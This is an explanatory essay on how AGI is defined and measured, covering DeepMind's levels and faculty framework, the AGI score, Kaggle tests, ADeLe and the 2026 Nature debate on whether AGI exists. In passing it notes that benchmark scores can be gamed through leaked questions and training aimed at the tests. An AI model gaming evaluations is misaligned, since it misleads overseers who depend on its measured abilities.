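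Marcus is an author of the definition, but he has since warned against inferring general intelligence from test results. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, don't establish flexibility in the real world. They cite *A Definition of AGI* in support, as a paper that insists on reliable performance beyond selected benchmarks. This is partly fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues tell examiners to rephrase questions and check for memorised answers, and they treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. But their paper also defines a system that does all the tasks as an AGI. Someone who thinks that no set of tasks could establish general intelligence has to reject that definition or treat the score only as evidence.

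Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their list of abilities is incomplete, that the examples are in English and tied to one culture, that other weights would be reasonable, and that the total AGI score could mislead. They mainly advise reporting a system's whole profile and not only its total. This answers most of Fourati's complaint, because anyone who reads the profile will see the zero for memory without needing a special kind of average. But news reports and forecasts have mostly quoted the total, and the paper itself puts the totals in its abstract.

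Deciding from a profile of scores whether a machine is generally intelligent requires a rule. The rule could require the machine to reach, on each ability separately, the level that 95% of well-educated adults reach. If the abilities were independent, about 60% of those adults would pass on all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and more would pass in practice because the abilities correlate in people. A machine couldn't make up for a missing ability with high scores on others. The typical adult would also count as generally intelligent, which a rule requiring an average or a perfect score wouldn't guarantee. A deaf adult would still fail, however, so the rule would need exceptions, and someone would have to decide which abilities a general intelligence may lack.

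## Google DeepMind's levels and cognitive profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues publish a total score and advise people to read the profile behind it. Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework gives no total. It compares a machine with people on ten mental faculties but doesn't specify which results would amount to AGI. An earlier DeepMind paper set thresholds but included no tests to go with them.

### Levels of AGI

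In November 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published *Levels of AGI*. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not the mechanism behind it. It should cover both how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can handle. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. Showing that a system could do a task should be enough, even if nobody has deployed it. The tasks should be ones people value in real life. Finally, the definition should set out stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

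Because a demonstration is enough, a system could count as AGI without earning any money, whereas the test that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in the same year was based on profit.

Morris and colleagues arranged AI systems in a grid, with performance on one side and generality on the other:

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator | – |
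| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none |

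"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so an AI's written English is compared with that of people fluent in English. A Competent AGI has to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought this level came closest to what people usually meant by AGI.

"Levels of AGI" leaves measurement to others and doesn't list the tasks, name any tests or specify how many tasks count as "most". A system that beats the median skilled adult on 60 tasks out of 100 is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means 80%. The ratings in the paper's grid are therefore informed judgements, not test results.

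The grid also has no obvious place for a system with a jagged profile. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) proposes an extra stage for systems that beat human experts at at least one task while keeping their general abilities. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) starts from the same six principles but defines three levels, the highest for systems that improve themselves without human help. The same principles can evidently lead to quite different scales.

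### Ten faculties and a human sample

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* supplies much of what the grid lacked. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because each draws on several of the others. Every faculty divides into narrower abilities. Memory, for example, includes remembering to buy milk at the shop and discarding outdated information.

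Examiners first give the machine a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, developers should not have seen them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with a completed upper secondary education, since many real situations require abilities that people develop through education. For each faculty, the examiners calculate the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms.

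*Levels of AGI* uses a different reference group and would compare a machine's translations with those of people who can translate. Most people in a representative sample can't translate at all, so a machine could beat the sample's median with quite poor translations.

A profile doesn't let strength in one faculty make up for weakness in another, but examiners still have to combine the scores within each faculty. The paper suggests using either a simple aggregate or a statistical model. Memory covers both knowledge of the world and recall of particular events, so a model with encyclopaedic knowledge that forgot every conversation could get a middling memory score. The AGI score's profile shows this kind of forgetting as a zero.

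Under the framework, examiners should also report how uncertain each result is, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a benchmark for this problem that Google launched in November 2026. It contains 544 elementary prompts and tests whether a model answers them, and slight variations of them, correctly every time.

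### What the Kaggle competition produced

The three profiles in the framework paper describe hypothetical systems. To get better tests for real systems, Google DeepMind opened a competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, on 17 March 2026. It offered $200,000 in prizes and gave entrants a month to design tests for the five faculties where tests were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

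GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). It tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. A model can report its uncertainty accurately and still act as if it were certain, so a test that only collects confidence ratings would miss this fault.

Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-designer zxsimon, describes games in which the player can gather resources by hand or build a farm to produce them later, and the goal changes halfway through. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but kept building.

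A third entry, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026), tests planning by asking models to draw up staff rosters with 105 to 3,360 slots. A conventional program finds the best possible roster, so each answer can be scored against it out of 100. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the small rosters by 97.7 to 88.1, but lost on the large ones by 31.2 to 47.6. Which model plans better therefore depends on the size of the problem, and a single planning score depends on how many problems of each size the test includes.

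These tests are useful, but they can't yet show how a machine ranks against people. Turn Bench had five human testers, who found the games trivial. A machine that beat all five might still be close to average, because a machine at the 55th percentile would beat five randomly chosen people about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Locating the 99th percentile takes a far larger sample, since only about one person in a hundred scores above it.

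zxsimon has doubts about the whole approach. Decades of research connect people's test scores with their success at work, but little comparable evidence exists for language models. A good test should therefore either resemble the real task closely or give stable results when the prompt changes, and by zxsimon's own account Turn Bench does neither.

### Above the median on everything

A machine that scored just above the human median on all ten faculties would have an unusual profile for a person, even though each score would be close to average. As with the AGI score's ten speed tests, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten if the faculties were unrelated, and one in eleven would if scores followed bell curves and every pair correlated at 0.5.

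The figure of one in eleven has a short proof. Write a person's score on faculty i as

score = (g + eᵢ) / √2

where g is common to all ten faculties and eᵢ is specific to one. The eleven numbers g, e₁, …, e₁₀ are independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero, so any two scores correlate at 0.5. A score is above the median when eᵢ is greater than −g. All ten are above it when −g is the smallest of the eleven numbers −g, e₁, …, e₁₀. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, each of these is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11.

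Scores for whole faculties may correlate more strongly with each other than scores on single tests do, because single tests contain more random error. But even with a correlation of 0.8 between faculties, only about 23% of people would be above the median in every faculty.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a machine above the median on all ten faculties as matching the abilities of at least half the sample and as likely to do well in many real situations, but doesn't call it an AGI. The machine would match at least half the sample on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the correlations between faculties were 0.5, one person in eleven would be below the median on all ten, and so worse than the machine at everything. Nine in eleven would be better than the machine at some things and worse at others.

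The paper's remarks about weaker profiles are harder to defend. It says that any system below the median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses", but by the same calculation, so do ten people in eleven. This is acceptable if it only means that most people are bad at something. But the paper also says that a system which lags behind humans in a single faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". If lagging behind means scoring below the median, the same is true of most humans.

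At the other extreme, the paper considers a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. The system could match almost anyone in the sample, but the paper still calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

The right threshold depends on what the machine is supposed to replace. The median is too high if an AGI only needs the breadth of an ordinary person. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, the threshold would have to fall to about the 14th percentile on each faculty for half the sample to meet it on all ten. But the median is too low if an AGI must be able to take over from whoever normally does a job, because employers choose accountants who are better than most people at accounting. The framework leaves this choice open, which is reasonable for a paper about measurement, but two people could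 therefore agree on a machine's profile and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

### Two lists of ten

The AGI score also has ten abilities, based on CHC theory, but the two lists don't match:

| Ability in the AGI score | Nearest place in Google DeepMind's list |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception; generation |
| Mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving |
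| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving; executive functions |
| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Visual processing | Perception; generation |
| Auditory processing | Perception; generation |
| Speed | None |
| None of its own | Attention; metacognition; social cognition |

Much of the difference comes from what Lee Cronbach in 1957 called the two disciplines of psychology. CHC theory comes from the one that studies how people differ, which can detect an ability only if some people have more of it than others. Nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists when it is behind a book, so a test of this would give nearly all adults the same score, and the scores would not correlate with scores on other tests.

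Google DeepMind's list relies more on experiments, brain imaging and studies of people with brain damage. In 1980, for example, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate but had trouble remembering the words they had read. Psychologists took this as evidence that memory for skills is separate from memory for facts. That inference does not depend on how much healthy people differ in either kind of memory.

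CHC theory includes speed because people differ reliably in how fast they think. Google DeepMind accepts that speed is partly cognitive, but a machine's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. Google DeepMind therefore recommends reporting speed alongside the profile instead of treating it as a faculty.

Both lists can be good summaries of research, because they organise different kinds of evidence, but a machine could do well on one and badly on the other. The AGI score gives only two points out of 100 for working out what other people believe, so poor social understanding might barely lower a machine's score, whereas Google DeepMind's profile would show a whole faculty below the median. Cognitive science narrows the candidates for such a list but does not choose among them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats its ten faculties as a hypothesis and a starting point.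 That caution is sensible, since the same first author, Ryan Burnell, and his colleagues found only three factors in language models' scores in their 2023 analysis.

### What a system does, and with what tools

The framework keeps the principle from *Levels of AGI* that examiners should judge a system by what it accomplishes, not by how it does so. The vision scientist David Marr similarly distinguished the problem that a brain or a computer solves from the method it uses. The principle is fair to machines because it doesn't fail them for being built differently from people, and it lets examiners test a model without first settling how it works.

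However, the taxonomy doesn't quite follow the principle. Its definition of reasoning excludes automatic pattern matching, so it depends on the method a system uses. A machine that always reached valid conclusions by matching patterns would pass a test of reasoning that measured only results. The best defence of the exclusion is that different methods eventually produce different results. A machine that has only stored familiar patterns should fail on problems with an unfamiliar structure, which is why the framework requires hidden and varied tasks. The taxonomy also includes the generation of inner thoughts, which it describes as something that may be impossible to evaluate.

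Google DeepMind wants examiners to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and customers use them together. The paper acknowledges that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. In the paper's example, a history test measures a system's ability to search and not its memory if the system can search the internet.

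The proposed safeguard is to give the human sample the same tools. This helps with a search engine, which most adults can use, but much less with Lothian's rosters. A model that can run code could call the program that finds the best answer and score 100 every time, while most people wouldn't know how to use that program. The comparison would then measure programming skill and reveal little about planning. It seems better to report each faculty both with and without tools, although some products can only be tested with them.

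### Measuring demands instead of percentiles

A percentile gives the share of people a machine outperforms, but not which tasks it can do, and it can't rise once the machine beats everyone. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative called ADeLe, which appeared in Nature in April 2026. They rate questions by how demanding they are, then find the level of demand a model can handle.

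ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for kinds of knowledge, and two are for other sources of difficulty (how unusual a question is and how long it takes). A language model uses written descriptions of each level to rate every question from 0 to 5 on each scale. For example, a question about the story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and gave them to 15 models.

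For each scale they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions on which some other demand was higher. They then fitted a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand, k determines how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would pull that percentage below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also wouldn't change if other models improved, whereas a score on the g factor would.

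The method can also predict successes and failures. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to make such predictions from the ratings. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o, the program scored 0.88 on benchmarks it had trained on and 0.83 on new ones. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, perhaps because the collection had few questions hard enough for o1 to fail. On new benchmarks, the program did better on average than a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions (0.75 against 0.69). Microsoft's *ADeLe* puts the method's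 accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o.

The ratings also show how hard it is to meet the framework's requirement for tasks aimed at one ability. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

ADeLe doesn't rank machines by human percentiles, but its scales were designed with human performance in mind. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people were supposed to succeed at each level as at the one below, which would make a 4 for attention about as impressive as a 4 for comprehension. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against human test results and found that the factor varied widely. It was about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension, so going up two levels would make success nearly 300 times rarer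 for attention but hardly any rarer for comprehension.

These factors are rough. Romero and colleagues had language models use the results of particular samples to estimate how the world's population would do. They tested the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's. The estimates were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 on an international test of school mathematics and science, where they also followed the true results less closely than the subgroup's unadjusted scores did. Still, the factors differ so much that the same number on two ADeLe scales probably doesn't mean the same thing.

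ADeLe has no level at which a model becomes an AGI. It is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task, because that decision depends on the task's demands rather than on how many people the model would outperform.

### One laboratory, several thresholds

Google DeepMind's founders have also given their own criteria. On the company's podcast in December 2025, Legg described a "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He reserved "full AGI" for a machine that covers everything human minds can achieve, including exceptional work in science and the arts. Demis Hassabis reserves "AGI" for a system with all the cognitive capacities of humans. He has suggested testing a machine by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that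 Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Passing Hassabis's test would be very good evidence of originality, but the test is hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, and one wrongly dated document or a hint from an examiner who knows the theory could give the answer away. As a threshold for general intelligence, the test excludes almost everyone. Other physicists in 1911 had the same information as Einstein, and even he needed several more years to derive general relativity. Passing would also not establish breadth, since scientific discovery is one entry under problem solving in the framework's taxonomy, and a machine might derive the theory but be very bad at following a conversation.

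All of these standards compare machines with people on mental, not physical, tasks, and are based on what a machine can do. They differ mainly in which people it has to match. Legg has put his name to several versions. *Levels of AGI* uses the median of people who have the relevant skill, *From AGI to ASI* uses roughly the median human, and his minimal AGI only has to do what people typically can. Google DeepMind has something close to a single scale, but has used "AGI" for different points on it.

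A machine at the 60th percentile of the representative sample on all ten faculties would probably be a minimal AGI by Legg's standard. It could easily fall short of a Competent AGI, because people who have a skill do better at it than the population as a whole. It would almost certainly fail Hassabis's test. If someone at Google DeepMind predicts AGI within two years, the forecast could therefore refer to machines of very different ability.

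## The 2026 claim in Nature that AGI already exists

In February 2026, a month before Google DeepMind published its list of faculties, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature Comment that AGI had already arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist and Leon Bergen a linguist, while David Danks works on philosophy and data science. Executives have made similar claims about their own companies' models, but Chen and colleagues give a detailed argument that doesn't depend on any single test.

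### The argument

Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition, on which a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic. (They set aside the view, which LeCun holds, that even humans lack it.)

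They then argue that general intelligence requires less than people often suppose. According to Johnson, who described the article for the university, it doesn't have to be perfect or cover every field, since no person manages either. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. It does need breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas.

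The evidence comes in three tiers. A system at the first, the Turing-test level, can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. A system at the expert level wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. A system at the superhuman level makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third for AGI, because hardly any human reaches it.

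In the last step of their argument, Chen and colleagues apply to machines the reasoning people use to judge one another: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." People infer that a colleague understands her work from what she says and how she solves problems, without looking inside her head, and usually on less evidence than already exists for language models.

The Nature article therefore treats test results as evidence of general intelligence, not as its definition. This avoids a problem with the Metaculus list, under which one Atari game can decide whether a system counts as AGI. But the article gives no rule for weighing failures against successes.

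The definition is also unclear about which human it refers to. No individual can do almost everything that people collectively can do, which includes translating Portuguese and auditing a bank. Chen, whom Johnson quotes, compares the models with individual people, which is a lower standard. But nearly everyone can remember next week what they learned today, and GPT-5 got no points for this in the AGI score. Chen and colleagues would have to count such memory among the exceptions that "almost all" allows.

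### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues answer many of the objections by pointing to a person, real or imagined, with the same limitation. To the objection that language models have no bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models state falsehoods confidently, but the paper notes that people have false memories too. Models also need far more examples than children do, which Chen and colleagues compare to a chess master who took ten years to learn but plays as well as another who took one year. Finally, they argue that a system can be intelligent even if it seldom acts unless given a task, as an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly would be even if it never spoke first.

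Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no internal picture of the world by arguing that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system has some of this ability if it can say what happens to a full glass bottle in a freezer and what would happen to a half-empty one.

Philosophers discussed these answers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Will Conner noticed a switch from "intelligent" to "generally intelligent". People would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, but this doesn't show that they would call it *generally* intelligent. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and then accuse critics of bias towards humans for mentioning bodies. Chen and colleagues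 could reply that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but Google DeepMind's taxonomy counts producing actions among the cognitive faculties.

The chess example works only if intelligence means the skill a player ends up with. Chollet would say that the player who took one year is more intelligent, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a skill is learned. Chen and colleagues can reject that definition, but the example doesn't justify doing so.

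Another problem is that Chen and colleagues answer the objections one at a time. They show that each limitation alone is compatible with general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that the combination is. Hawking had no use of his limbs, but he formed his own goals and remembered last week's conversations. Chen and colleagues don't give an example of a person who had all of the limitations at once.

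*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but argues that the bigger problem is the question of whether AGI already exists. If human-level intelligence consists of many interrelated abilities, a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Uneven ability profiles such as GPT-5's fit this description well.

### Turing's test and the 73% result

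Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also on Daily Nous, notes that Turing hardly used the word "intelligence" outside the title, so it isn't obvious that he would have drawn conclusions about *general* intelligence.

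Researchers at the same university ran a version of this game in 2025. Judges talked for five minutes with a person and a language model, and they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The researchers had told the model to play a shy young adult who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, it passed as the human only 36% of the time.

A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judge could only guess. The model scored 73%, so judges were detecting a real difference between it and the people, but they mistook the model's style for the human one. The instructions doubled the model's score without giving it new knowledge or reasoning ability, so the result depends a good deal on role-playing.

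An earlier experiment by one of the researchers, Cameron Jones, gives another reason for caution. GPT-3.5 passed for human in 14% of games, according to Communications of the ACM, while real people passed in 63% and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned people's statements into questions, passed in 27%. Hardly anyone would conclude that ELIZA was more generally intelligent than GPT-3.5. Jones thinks such a test could check for a flexible social intelligence, which a customer service chatbot might need, but finds it hard to say whether it can detect anything more general. Chen and colleagues are right to place conversation in only the lowest of their three tiers.

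### Block's look-up table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block published the best-known objection to judging intelligence by conversation. He imagined a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins exactly as the present one has, and prints the next line. It would pass the Turing test but be no more intelligent than a jukebox, because all the intelligence would belong to the programmers. Since different processes can produce the same correct outputs, Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

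Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge types 500 characters in all, and that English leaves on average two plausible choices for each character, given those before it. The list would have to cover

2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵⁰

different inputs, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew that the machine was impossible in practice, but it only has to be conceivable to refute a *definition* of intelligence as the right outputs.

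Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, uses Block's table against Chen and colleagues' opening definition. His objection succeeds against the definition but is weaker against their inference from evidence. If a real system copes with inputs that nobody could have stored, it must be working out its answers from something far more compact than a list. It might be using a general ability or a large collection of narrow methods, but it can't be using Block's table. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

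His argument about background knowledge is better. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing imitation apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we know roughly how people come to speak and reason, and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text. Asking for more evidence from the machine is therefore good reasoning and needn't be prejudice. The argument is stronger because researchers have yet to show how far the positive manifold in machines extends beyond benchmarks.

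This justifies a higher standard of evidence, but the shopper could still cut the apple open or plant its seeds. Maudlin rules out some equivalent checks, because he would not accept outputs alone as proof of intelligence, however good they were. He wants the process to be suitably similar to the human one, though he concedes that nobody yet understands how the human one works.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism. But functionalists usually define mental states by their role inside a system as well as by inputs and outputs, so they can agree with Block that the table has no mind. The table refutes behaviourism, which ignores a system's internal workings. Chen and colleagues avoid behaviourism as long as they treat behaviour only as evidence of intelligence.

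### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Nature printed a short reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and Marcus put a longer version online. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues make their case only by changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant flexible, robust competence in a wide range of environments, and kept broadly that meaning for years. They are right that most early users of the term had such flexibility in mind, but its meaning varied more than they suggest. Gubrud's 1997 definition required machines that could replace people in industrial and military work, and OpenAI adopted an economic definition in 2018.

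Quattrociocchi and colleagues' best evidence comes from a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same ratings by different criteria. This difference became visible in their behaviour when the evidence was thin or conflicting. People then tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi's team also cites medical tests in which models remained accurate after researchers removed information needed for the answer, which suggests that the models reached it some other way.

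Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could also explain such a low figure, and a forecast can't show what a machine can do.

The qualities that Quattrociocchi and colleagues find missing include persistent goals, long chains of reasoning, reliability under uncertainty, and transfer to new fields without special tuning, but they set no threshold for any of these. METR's later measurements of time horizons have weakened their objection about long tasks. They also write that similarity of behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence, which, taken literally, would mean that no performance could ever persuade them.

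That position is hard to combine with their use of failures as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence, and consider a test it may pass or fail:

P(H) = P(pass) × P(H | pass) + P(fail) × P(H | fail)

Anyone who counts failure on a test as evidence against general intelligence must count success on the same test as at least weak evidence for it. Suppose a critic gives H a probability of 30%, thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely, and would lower the probability to 10% after a fail. A pass must then raise it to 50%, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3.

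A more consistent critic could therefore say in advance what evidence would persuade them. For example, examiners might apply the news study's method in twenty unfamiliar fields, remove crucial evidence from half of the cases, and check whether the model withholds judgement only in those cases. The same standard applies to Chen and colleagues. If poor memory, invented facts and slow learning don't count against general intelligence, then improving on these weaknesses can't count for it. They could name a failure that would change their minds, such as being unable to handle ordinary but unfamiliar kinds of problems.

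### When many successes point to one ability

The number of tests that a system passes matters less than whether the tests could have exposed a lack of general ability. Compare two hypotheses about a model. If it has a general ability, it passes 90% of tasks of any kind. If it has only separate skills, it passes 90% of tasks of the kinds its developers prepared it for and 30% of the rest. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

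| Result | Calculation | Support for a general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passes on familiar kinds of task | (0.9 / 0.9)¹⁰ | 1 (none) |
| One pass on an unfamiliar kind | 0.9 / 0.3 | 3 to 1 |
| Five passes on different unfamiliar kinds | (0.9 / 0.3)⁵ | 243 to 1 |
| One failure on an unfamiliar kind | 0.1 / 0.7 | 1 to 7 |

Real evidence is never as clean as these invented figures. Success on five unfamiliar tasks that can all be solved with the same trick is little more evidence than success on one, and outsiders seldom know what a developer prepared a model for. But the calculation explains why reasonable people weigh the same scores so differently. Someone who thinks developers have trained their models for olympiads and PhD-level questions will see an olympiad gold medal as weak evidence of generality.

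In March, a month after Chen and colleagues claimed that AGI already exists, the leading models failed ARC-AGI-3, which counted against the claim. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the same test in September. That gave the claim much better evidence than it had when it was published, though the test's games are only one kind of unfamiliar task.

### Whether the tests measure what their names suggest

Adding up successes also assumes that each test measures the ability it is named after. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues challenged this assumption in a 2021 paper. They argued that AI researchers had mistakenly treated influential benchmarks, which contain limited collections of images or sentences, as measures of vision or language in general. They thought benchmarks should serve narrower purposes that their designers state clearly.

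Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well designers had done this since. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for "benchmark" and "language model" or "LLM", which left 2,189. A language model cut these to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure.

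| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Only complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for concepts whose meaning is contested. About two thirds of the benchmarks included no human comparison, so their scores can't establish human-level ability without further research.

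The lack of statistics matters when gaps between models are small. If one model gets 84 of 100 questions right and another gets 80, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be luck.

The way designers choose questions can also make a benchmark misleading. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied partly on material chosen for convenience. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students take it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

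The review also has limits. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out many tests that companies released themselves.

Later work has mostly sharpened the criticism. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a parallel review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which identified nine systemic problems, including misaligned incentives and gaming. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. That conclusion is too strong where only the evidence is missing, because a test can work well before anyone has checked it, although nobody is justified in citing it with much confidence until then.

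*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 benchmarks, including some for safety, by comparing their results. Two tests of mathematics should agree closely (convergent validity), and a test of mathematics should agree less closely with a test of something else (discriminant validity). The second requirement is in tension with the search for general intelligence, because agreement among all the tests would fit two explanations. A critic could say that the tests fail to separate different abilities, while Chen and colleagues could say that one general ability lies behind them all.

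Kearns offers some comfort to anyone who relies on accumulating evidence. Even if each mathematics benchmark is faulty, he argues, many of them together should give a better estimate, because their errors tend to cancel. How much they cancel depends on whether the errors are related. For n tests, each with an error of standard deviation σ and every pair of errors correlated at r, the error of the average is

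σ × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

If 25 tests each have an error of 10 points, their average is off by about 2 points when the errors are unrelated, but by about 7 when they correlate at 0.5. Leaked questions and training aimed at the tests tend to raise many scores together, so adding more tests of the same sort may not make the average much more accurate.

### The mathematics of 2026

Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed early AI successes on Paul Erdős's list of open problems. They wrote that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, and that the models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques. By September this no longer adequately described what AI could do in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI announced that one of its models, not yet released, had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow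 and is among the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours.

This result considerably strengthens Chen and colleagues' argument. The "stochastic parrot" objection holds that language models only recombine patterns from their training data, so they must fail on truly new problems. A model that solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations refutes that prediction, even if it did so by recombining known methods, as human mathematicians often do. The result also belongs near the top of Chen and colleagues' scale, in the tier they had said a general intelligence did not have to reach.

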